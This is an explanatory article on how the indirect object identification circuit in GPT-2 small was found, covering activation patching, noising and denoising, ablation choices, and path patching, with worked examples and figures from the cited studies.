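# How indirect object identification circuits are found in language models: path patching and the roles of attention heads

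## The task, the model and the parts of an attention head

In indirect object identification (IOI), a language model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, after the giver's name has already appeared twice. For example, it should add "Mary" to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Even quite small models do this reliably. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the behaviour in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, to 26 of its 144 attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. The paper is a study in mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers examine the inside of a trained network to try to work out what procedure it carries out. Its method for finding the heads became the usual starting point for similar studies.

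### The prompts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the example sentence, Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). Most of the analysis concerns five token positions.

| Label | Token in the example | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| IO | Mary | the indirect object's name, which is the right answer |
| S1 | John | the first mention of the subject |
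| S1+1 | went | the token directly after S1 |
| S2 | John | the second mention of the subject |
| END | to | the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts what comes next |

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates. In most of them, two friends go somewhere or find something, and one then gives an object to the other. Two templates have no gift and instead describe a long argument, after which one person "said to" the other. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words.

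Each of these words is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, so S2 is at the same position in every prompt built from one template. Researchers can therefore average a head's activity at S2 over many prompts, or copy it from one prompt to another, without mixing up grammatical roles. However, the data leaves out names that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, and many of these names are uncommon or non-Western.

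Each template comes in two orders. In an ABBA prompt the IO name comes first, as in the example (Mary, John, John, then the answer, Mary). In a BABA prompt the S name comes first: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Using both orders rules out some simple shortcuts. A model that always repeated the first name in the sentence would get only the ABBA prompts right, and one that repeated the most frequent name would get every prompt wrong. The order also changes the token at S1+1, which is "went" in the ABBA example and "and" in the BABA one.

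### GPT-2 small and the residual stream

GPT-2 small is the smallest GPT-2 model. According to its Hugging Face model card, *GPT-2*, it has 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and was trained to guess the next word in text from web pages. It is a transformer with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately.

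At every token position, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, which starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position. Each head and each MLP reads the current vectors and adds its result to them. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the channel through which all layers communicate, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares it to a shared memory. What a component writes stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 9 can directly use what a head in layer 3 wrote.

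After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at each position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to give probabilities for the next token. For IOI, only the logits at END matter.

MLPs work on one position at a time, so only attention heads can move information between positions. Some set of heads must therefore carry Mary's name, or something that stands for it, from near the start of the sentence to the last word. This is why Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads and left the MLPs running as they were.

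### Inside an attention head

A head does two jobs. It decides how much to take from each earlier position, and it decides what to take. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as the head receives it. The head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

In GPT-2 small each of these has 64 numbers, a twelfth of the stream's width. To compute the output at position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j \le i$. A softmax turns these products into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, which brings it back to 768 numbers so it can be added to the residual stream.

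The four matrices only ever act in pairs, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, and it is easier to think about the pairs. Substituting the definitions gives

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

(The formulas leave out biases, the normalisation of the head's input and a constant that scales the dot products. Wang and colleagues store the matrices the other way round, so they write $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$ for the same thing.)

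The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes from there. The two are separate, so a head whose OV matrix copies names will copy whichever name it attends to, even if it is the wrong one. Suppose a head at END puts 0.7 of its attention on Mary and 0.3 on the first John. It writes $0.7\,W_{OV}x_{\text{Mary}} + 0.3\,W_{OV}x_{\text{John}}$ into the stream at END. If the OV matrix turns each name's vector into one that the unembedding matrix maps to the same name, the head raises both names' logits, Mary's more than John's.

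An earlier head can affect a later one through the later head's query, key or value input. Changing the query at END changes which keys best match it. Changing the key at an earlier position makes that position a better or worse match, and changing the value there alters what the later head copies. Much of the work on the IOI circuit is finding out which of these inputs carries the effect.

The weighted average also makes IOI harder than it seems. A head at END with 0.3 of its attention on each of the two Johns writes almost the same vector as a head with 0.6 on a single John, so it is hard to tell at END which name occurs twice. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that records and edits models' internal activity, makes this point and suggests that S2 is the natural place to detect the repetition, because the current token there is John and a head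 only has to match it against an earlier John. Another head can then move the result to END. By this reasoning, a model with a single layer of attention probably could not do the task.

### Logit difference

To measure how well a model does, and how much worse it does after an intervention, researchers mostly use the logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit(IO)} - \text{logit(S)}$$

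A positive value means that the right name scores higher. The TransformerLens tutorial runs GPT-2 small on a BABA prompt about a trip to the store, in which John hands over a bottle of milk and the right answer is again Mary. The logit is 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John", a difference of 2.74. The probabilities are 70.07% and 4.54%, a ratio of about 15. This ratio is $e^{2.74}$ because the softmax divides both exponentials by the same total, so the logit difference equals the difference between the two log probabilities.

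The other likely continuations in that example are "the" (4.67%), "them" (4.11%) and "his" (2.73%). Subtracting one name's logit from the other's mostly separates the choice between the two names from the choice between a name, an article and a pronoun. In GPT-2 small, a bias just before the output also favours John over Mary by about one logit, regardless of the sentence. Using each pair of names in both roles cancels this bias, because John is then the right answer as often as the wrong one.

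The final residual stream is a sum that includes the output of every head and MLP, and the logits are a linear function of it, apart from the normalisation step. The logit difference, unlike a probability, can therefore be split approximately into one contribution from each head and each MLP.

Across 100,000 generated prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to the IO name being about 35 times as probable as the S name. The IO name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts. Its mean probability was only 49% because most of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names.

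*GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a blog post by ronakrm, tests the model on every BABA prompt that the templates and word lists allow, about nine million in total. It reports that the model gave the S name a higher logit than the IO name on 1.348% of them. These failures cluster on particular names. When Lisa gives something to Katie, the mean logit difference is 0.02, compared with 1.8 when Lisa gives something to anyone else on the list. GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large fail on only 0.044% and 0.064% of the same prompts.

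GPT-2 small does much worse under a stricter score. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) counted a success only when the first word the model produced was the IO name. GPT-2 small succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys" and on 7.5% of the rest. When they redrew the prompts with other random seeds, the failure rate for "the keys" never fell below 75%, so the choice of object affects this score, even though it looks like filler.

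*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also scored the model's top choice. On its own set of prompts, GPT-2 small got 92% and Llama-3.1 8B, which is about sixty times larger, got 71%. The larger model probably scored lower because it prefers some other reasonable continuation, not because it is worse at working out who received the drink. This score counts such a continuation as a failure, while the logit difference ignores it.

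### Circuits and the three-step algorithm

Researchers can draw a model's computation as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs. An edge runs from one component to another when the second receives the first one's output. In a transformer, the residual stream connects every head to every head in later layers, so the full graph is dense. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Wang and colleagues treat each head at a particular token position as a separate node, and their circuit of 26 heads includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

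Researchers can test the claim that a subgraph is the circuit for IOI by removing the task-relevant information from everything else and checking whether the model still does the task. Removing it well usually involves matched prompts with three unrelated names. The claim covers only the model's behaviour on a given set of prompts, not everything those heads do in ordinary text. This kind of circuit is also coarser than the kind in Chris Olah and colleagues' 2020 work on image models, because its nodes are whole components rather than features, which are meaningful directions in the network's internal space.

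Wang and colleagues proposed that the circuit implements a simple algorithm that identifies all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John), discards any name that occurs more than once (John), and outputs the name that remains (Mary). Their main groups of heads correspond to these steps. One group detects the repetition, another steers attention away from the repeated name, and a third copies the remaining name to the output. The algorithm gives no answer when the sentence repeats both names, but the model can still succeed there, as the forum post *GPT-2′s IOI behavior is defined where the paper’s algorithm isn’t* observes.

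They picked the task largely because such an algorithm exists. They wanted a linguistically meaningful behaviour that a person could also write down as a short procedure, so that they would have something definite to look for in the model. The task is also practical, because the answer is one token with one obvious wrong alternative, and a script can produce any number of prompts. These criteria favour behaviour that is easy to explain, so success on IOI is weak evidence that the same methods will explain the rest of what a language model does.

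The task later became popular for practical reasons. Small models can do it, so experiments need little computing power. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran their main analysis on a laptop in about twenty minutes. A detailed answer had also been published, so anyone with a new method had something to compare it with. Mueller and colleagues call IOI one of the most studied tasks in the field and included it, with 40,000 generated prompts, for that reason. They chose two of their other tasks because hardly anyone had studied them, out of concern that methods tuned on the same few examples might not improve in general. *Beyond Patching* (November 2026) still includes IOI among its eleven test tasks, and uses 15 paraphrases of each IOI prompt, compared with five for every other task.

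The IOI task is also now so well known that an AI agent's agreement with the 2022 circuit is poor evidence that the agent found anything for itself. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an automated researcher on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and checked whether it could rediscover the roles of heads in published circuits. When they asked the model about the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed heads by layer and number, along with their roles, because it had memorised the paper. Memory did not explain all of the agent's performance, since its accuracy dropped sharply when they scrambled most of its experimental results.

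## How activation patching measures one component's effect

Activation patching measures how much one component contributes to a behaviour. Researchers run a model on one prompt, replace the component's output with its output from another prompt, and recompute everything that depends on it. The resulting change in the prediction is the component's effect. For IOI, they might take one head's output from a sentence where Mary is the giver and insert it while the model processes a sentence where John is the giver. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks, the head carries information the model uses to choose between the names.

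### Origin in causal mediation analysis

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how a cause produces its effect. In an example from Judea Pearl, a drug treats a disease but gives headaches to some patients, who then take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The aspirin is a mediator because part of the drug's effect on the disease passes through it.

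Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this idea to gender bias in language models. The prompt corresponds to the drug, the prediction to the patient's health, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find how much of this change passes through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it has when the prompt says "man". They could do this because the same model can be run on both prompts, whereas a doctor can't both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from them.

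In GPT-2 small, changing where ten attention heads attend had as much effect on one set of sentences as changing where all 144 attend. Results like this make it reasonable to look for small circuits.

### Three runs and a score

For IOI, patching needs two prompts that match token by token. The clean prompt could be the usual example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The counterfactual prompt, which many papers call the corrupted prompt, could have the other name at S2: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is then "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

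1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher stores the output of every head.
2. In the counterfactual run, the model processes the counterfactual prompt, and the researcher records the logits.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the counterfactual prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one head's output with the stored clean one. All later layers compute their results from the altered residual stream.

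The score is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

Here $LD$ is the logit difference, which is always Mary's logit minus John's because the names keep their clean roles in all three runs. Suppose it is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the counterfactual run and −2.1 in the patched run. The effect is then $(-2.1 + 3.5)/(3.5 + 3.5) = 0.2$, so patching this head alone closes a fifth of the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it restored the clean value. A negative effect means the head's clean output pushed the model further towards the wrong name. Researchers repeat the patched run for each of the 144 heads and plot the effects as a grid.

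### Noising and denoising

The procedure above is called denoising because it puts a clean activation into a counterfactual run. Noising puts a counterfactual activation into a clean run. Denoising tests whether restoring a component is enough to bring the behaviour back, while noising tests whether breaking the component is enough to destroy the behaviour. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use two small circuits to show why the two methods are not symmetric.

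In both circuits, heads A and B feed a later head C, and only C affects the output directly. In the AND circuit, C adds 4 to the logit difference only when it receives a signal from both A and B. In the OR circuit, a signal from either is enough. A and B carry this signal only on the clean prompt, so in both circuits the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one.

| Patch | Logit difference, AND circuit | Logit difference, OR circuit |
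|---|---|---|
| Noise A alone | 4 → 0 | 4 → 4 |
| Noise A and B | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 |
| Denoise A alone | 0 → 0 | 0 → 4 |
| Denoise A and B | 0 → 4 | 0 → 4 |

Patching one head at a time reveals A and B in the AND circuit only with noising, and in the OR circuit only with denoising. In each case the other method gives both heads a score of zero, even though the circuit can't work without at least one of them.

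GPT-2 small contains something close to an OR circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three heads that normally copy the answer to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Backups usually make up for only part of the loss, so according to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising still tends to reveal the original head but understates its contribution.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the disagreement between noising and denoising to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 small. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did, since both methods detect contributions that add up. On IOI, the OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same role, while the AND connections typically came from heads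 with different roles. One would expect this if the heads within a group can replace each other but the steps of the algorithm can't. It also means that the usual search, which uses only noising, tends to leave out redundant heads.

The size of the disagreement has a simple formula. Write $Y(p, h)$ for the logit difference when the model runs on prompt $p$ but one head has its output from prompt $h$, with $c$ for clean and $f$ for counterfactual. Then

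$$\text{noising effect} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,f), \qquad \text{denoising effect} = Y(f,c) - Y(f,f)$$

$$\text{interaction} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,f) - Y(f,c) + Y(f,f)$$

The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. For head A, it is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4 in the AND circuit and 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4 in the OR circuit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the interaction is zero when the later layers only add the contributions of the head and the rest of the model. Otherwise, its size depends on how nonlinearly the later layers combine these contributions, and on how much changing the prompt alters both the head's output and the signals that bypass the head.

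Noising and denoising should therefore rank heads more similarly when the clean and counterfactual prompts are more alike, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this when they ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small both ways. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the counterfactual prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation on IOI fell to 0.15, so the choice between noising and denoising largely determines which heads look important in that model. Noising undervalued the backup heads. Denoising assigned almost no importance to the heads that detect the repeated name, because their output matters only when other heads are also in their clean state.

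Single-head scores also don't predict the effect of patching many heads together. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with their outputs on three-name prompts lowered the logit difference by 3.68. It fell further when Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced only the 26 heads of the published circuit.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Noising is one way to remove a component's information, and ablation is the general name for doing so. There are three common replacements for a head's output:

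- Zero ablation sets it to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over some set of prompts.
- Resample ablation sets it to the head's output on another prompt. When the other prompt is a matched counterfactual, this is the same as noising.

Any replacement of a head's output can disrupt the model in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes the head's information about the current prompt, which is the effect researchers want to measure. Spoofing inserts false information. For example, after resampling, a head that copies names might insert "Susan" into the model's processing of a sentence about Mary and John. Replacing the output with zero can also disrupt the model, because the head's normal output may never be close to zero, and later layers may rely on its average output as a constant.

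Li and Janson estimated how much of the damage is spoofing by searching for the constant replacement that does the least damage. This constant carries no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. They compared the methods on every head and MLP in GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts, and checked how closely each method's ranking of components agreed with the ranking from matched counterfactual prompts.

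| Replacement | Least possible damage, as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over three-name prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |

For a typical component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation is unrelated to the information the component carried. Wang and colleagues had already found zero ablation noisy and switched to mean ablation.

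### Why the average comes from ABC prompts

Averaging activations over a set of prompts removes what varies across the prompts and keeps what they have in common, so the choice of prompts matters. For example, a head might detect at S2 that the current name has appeared before. The name varies across IOI prompts, so averaging over them blurs it. But every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the average would still contain the signal that the name is a repeat. Later heads could still use that signal, and the knockout would understate the head's importance.

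Wang and colleagues therefore averaged activations over ABC prompts, which use the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the average contains no information about a repeated name.

They also computed a separate average for each template, because the same position may hold a name in one template and a verb in another. Averaging within a template keeps the grammatical information that the rest of the model needs, such as which positions hold names.

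Such an experiment can't detect processing that IOI and ABC prompts share. A head that determines that the next word should be a name may be essential to completing the sentence, but it has the same role on ABC prompts, so replacing its output with its average over those prompts has little effect. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives a very clear example of this.

In this 2024 paper's toy transformer, one connection carries only information about token positions. It belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, because the positions are the same in both prompts.

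### What different counterfactual prompts reveal

Patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to change an IOI prompt, shown here for the clean names "Mary and John … John":

| Counterfactual names | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| Alice and John … John | the identity of the IO name |
| Mary and John … Mary | which name is the answer, and where it stands |
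| John and Mary … Mary | which name is the answer, but not where it stands |
| Mary and John … Alice | whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all of these |

Researchers can explore with small changes, since a small change narrows down what a component tracks. To confirm a whole circuit, they need changes that cover everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

Zhang and Nanda showed how much this choice matters. They denoised each head in GPT-2 small on 500 IOI prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. They corrupted the prompts either by replacing S2 with the IO name or by adding large random numbers (Gaussian noise) to the embedding of S2. They also compared three metrics: the logit difference, the probability of the IO name, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's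 whole output distribution is from the clean run's.

The table gives the number of heads they detected in five of the groups that Wang and colleagues described. Name movers copy the answer to the output, and negative name movers make that answer less likely. Duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that a name is repeated, and S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to that name.

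| Change to S2 | Metric | Name movers | Duplicate token | S-inhibition | Induction | Negative name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other name | Probability | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Other name | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Other name | KL divergence | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Noise | Probability | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
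| Noise | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Every head detected was already in the published circuit, but even the best combination found only eight of the circuit's 26 heads. A lower threshold would have found more, but might also have included irrelevant ones.

Zhang and Nanda found the missing name movers when they replaced S1 and the IO name with random names and left S2 unchanged. Five of the six combinations of change and metric then detected all three name movers, and none detected an S-inhibition head. This is probably because the counterfactual prompt no longer contains "Mary". A restored S-inhibition head can still redirect the name movers' attention, but they have no "Mary" to copy, so only a head that writes the name itself can restore the answer.

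A more recent rerun in Munigety's *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) fits this pattern. Munigety patched each head at END, using pairs of prompts with different names in the same order. The three name movers, heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, had the largest positive effects, and head 10.7 had a strongly negative one.

### The trouble with Gaussian noise

Noise is convenient because it needs no second prompt, but it can put the model in a state that no real text would produce. For example, Wang and colleagues had found that head 0.10 helps with IOI by attending from S2 to S1 and signalling the repetition. When Zhang and Nanda used noise, their scores made the head look harmful, clearly for probability and KL divergence and less so for the logit difference. This didn't happen when they put the other name at S2 instead. They found that the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise.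 The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly.

On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the IO name. After a swap at S2, they attended just as strongly to the new correct name. After noise, they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so the noise had evidently damaged more than the information about who was giving the drink.

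Noise has caused similar problems outside IOI. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that noise led to repeated characters, code fragments or other broken text in six of ten test cases. A broken baseline can inflate the recovery scores. The study's main findings held when neutral words replaced the noise, so noisy experiments are not always wrong, but they need this kind of check. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens whenever a suitable replacement exists.

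### Why probability can hide opposing heads

When Zhang and Nanda swapped the name at S2 and measured effects by probability, they failed to detect 11.10, one of the two negative name movers. The original IO name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the counterfactual run, so restoring a head that opposes this name could lower its probability by at most 0.03. The average effect over all heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the threshold for detection at −0.027. A head therefore had to remove nearly all of the remaining probability to be detected, and the effect of head 11.10 was only −0.022.

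Under noise, the IO name kept a probability of 0.13, so it could fall further, and both negative heads were visible. With ABC prompts, the probability was only 0.0005, and neither head was visible. The logit difference has no lower bound, and it showed both heads in all of these cases.

Measuring effects by probability also makes equal contributions look unequal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference mostly avoids this problem because it is roughly linear in each component's output.

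The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises both when the right name's logit goes up and when the wrong name's goes down. In a counterfactual run, the model gives the wrong name a much higher logit, so a patch that only damages the model and flattens its predictions will raise the score. Checking the two logits separately usually reveals this. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, which takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics conflict.

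### What a total effect leaves out

Even with good prompts and a good metric, patching a head measures only its total effect, which combines what the head writes directly to the logits with how it changes the behavior of later components. Zhang and Nanda's results include both head 5.5, an induction head, and head 9.9, a name mover, but the scores don't distinguish their roles. Head 5.5 acts at S2, so its signal can affect the prediction at END only if later heads carry it there.

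Suppose that noising head A lowers the logit difference by 3 and noising a later head B lowers it by 1. Different circuits could produce these same two scores. A might write 2 directly to the logits and contribute the other 1 through B. It might write nothing directly and send 1 through B and 2 through another head. It might also write all 3 directly, while B gets its information from elsewhere.

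Denoising has the same problem. A name mover's clean output already reflects what every earlier head computed on the clean prompt, so restoring it can bring back the right answer while the heads that detected the repetition are still in their counterfactual state. The score therefore doesn't show which of those heads the name mover depends on. To find out, researchers have to change what one head sends to another while keeping the first head's other effects fixed.

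## How path patching isolates one connection

Path patching changes what one attention head sends to one chosen part of the model, while everything else the head does stays the same. Wang and colleagues introduced it in the IOI paper to distinguish heads that write the answer themselves from heads that only influence later ones. They call the head the sender and the chosen part of the model the receiver. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits.

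### The four forward passes

Path patching uses four forward passes, each a single run of the model on a prompt. It needs two matched prompts, an IOI prompt and an ABC prompt with three unrelated names. For example, the sender could be head 7.9 and the receiver could be head 9.9's query at END.

1. The model processes the ABC prompt, and the researcher stores the output of every head.
2. The model processes the IOI prompt, and the researcher stores every head's output again.
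3. The model processes the IOI prompt a second time, but the researcher fixes every head's output at its stored IOI value, except for head 7.9, which gets its ABC output. The researcher saves the query that head 9.9 would form under these conditions.
4. The model processes the IOI prompt once more, and the researcher replaces only head 9.9's query with the saved one. Head 7.9 behaves normally again, and so does everything after head 9.9.

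The connection's importance is how much the logit difference drops from the second pass to the fourth. Wang and colleagues averaged this drop over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The third pass freezes the other heads because head 7.9 also feeds the heads in layer 8, and some of these feed head 9.9. If the layer 8 heads weren't frozen, the saved query would mix head 7.9's direct effect with its effect through them. The fourth pass is necessary because head 9.9 is also frozen in the third, so its new query can't affect the output yet. When the receiver is the final residual stream, no heads come after it, so the third pass is enough.

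Wang and colleagues froze only the attention heads. The MLPs and normalisation steps run as usual and respond to the change in the sender, so a "direct" connection is one that doesn't pass through another attention head. If the MLP in layer 8 transforms something that head 7.9 wrote, and head 9.9 reads the result, this counts as part of the direct connection between the two heads. Likewise, a head's direct effect on the logits includes whatever later MLPs do with its output.

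Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP except the first, but failed when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first. Some connections in the circuit may therefore depend on MLPs that the circuit leaves out.

Experiments can differ in what they freeze. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a mathematical treatment of interventions on neural networks, defines path patching with three sets of variables: senders, receivers and frozen variables. In simpler experiments, nothing is frozen. The saved query then includes the sender's effects on the receiver by every route, so the result doesn't show whether the two are directly connected.

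### Direct and indirect effects in a small network

In a simple example with two heads, head A writes a signal that equals 1 on the IOI prompt and 0 on the ABC prompt. A later head B reads this signal and copies it to its output. The logit difference is twice A's signal plus B's output, so it is 3 on the IOI prompt and 0 on the ABC prompt.

| Experiment on the IOI prompt | Signal from A that reaches the logits | Signal from A that reaches B | Logit difference | Drop |
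|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Noise A (ordinary patching) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Patch only A → logits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Patch only A → B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary patching measures a total effect of 3 for A. Path patching splits this into a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of 1 through B.

Path patching can distinguish whether A affects the output directly or only through B, which ordinary patching leaves ambiguous. If A affects the output only through B, patching the direct connection from A to the logits changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this patch does change the prediction if A also affects the output directly and B only strengthens or partly cancels A's signal.

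The terms come from causal inference. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, defines the direct effect as the change in the outcome when the cause changes but the mediator keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change when the cause keeps its old value and the mediator takes the value it would have had after the change. Write $Y(s,t)$ for the logit difference when the logits receive signal $s$ from A and head B receives signal $t$. Then

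$$\text{direct} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1), \qquad \text{indirect} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0), \qquad \text{total} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$$

In the toy network, $Y(s,t) = 2s + t$. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because this formula is linear. Suppose a later step caps the logit difference at 2. The four values become $Y(1,1) = 2$, $Y(0,1) = 1$, $Y(1,0) = 2$ and $Y(0,0) = 0$. The total effect is 2, but the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 0, so their sum is one less than the total. Cutting the connection to B doesn't change the logit difference because A's direct signal is already enough to reach the cap.

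In a variant of the aspirin example, Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect on this patient because it does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone doesn't help either, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient.

Pearl proved that, even in nonlinear systems, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. These two effects are measured from different starting points, so in patching, one route has to be noised and the other denoised. In the capped network, noising the route through B leaves the logit difference unchanged. Restoring A's direct signal in a run on the ABC prompt raises the logit difference from 0 to 2. Adding the two effects, 0 + 2, gives the correct total.

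Real transformers are nonlinear in several places, including the MLPs, the softmax in each head and the normalisation before the logits. The mismatch between the effects of restoring and noising a head can be large. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues restored the clean output of head 9.9 on ABC prompts, the logit difference rose by 2.575. When they noised the same head on IOI prompts, it fell by only 0.294.

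Later heads probably account for much of this gap, because some of them compensate when head 9.9 stops working. Path patching to the logits freezes them, so it can show a large direct effect for a head whose removal hardly changes the prediction. Both results are correct, but only the removal result includes the later heads' reactions. Wang and colleagues used ordinary patching in experiments where they needed to include those reactions.

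### The backward search

Path patching tests a particular connection, so researchers must choose which connections to test. Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backward. They patched the connection from each head to the logits, took the heads with the largest effects, and used the inputs of those heads as the next receivers.

| Receiver | Position of the sender's output | Heads found |
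|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | END | Name movers and negative name movers |
| Queries of the name movers | END | S-inhibition heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | S2 | Duplicate token heads and induction heads |
| Keys of the induction heads | S1+1 | Previous token heads |

At every step they measured the effect on the logit difference, not on the receiver itself. In the last step, for example, a changed key alters where an induction head attends, which alters what the S-inhibition heads receive and, in turn, where the name movers attend. For such cases, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest measuring something inside the model instead, such as how much a name mover attends to the IO name.

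The search involves some judgement because each head has three inputs. For the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues tested all three. The values had the largest effect and the queries had no significant effect, while the keys led them to three more heads with less clear attention patterns. For the name movers, they used an argument to narrow the search to the queries. These heads seemed simply to copy the names they attended to, so the values needed little explanation, and the IO name comes early in the sentence, so its key probably holds little information about the task. The argument is plausible, but the search would have missed any head that acts mainly through the name movers' keys or values.

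Like other searches that rely on noising, this one can miss redundant heads. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only when they knocked out the name movers and repeated the first step.

The number of forward passes grows quickly. For one set of receivers in GPT-2 small, the first two passes run once per pair of prompts, and the last two run once per sender for each pair. With 144 possible senders, this makes up to 290 passes per pair, or 58,000 for 200 pairs.

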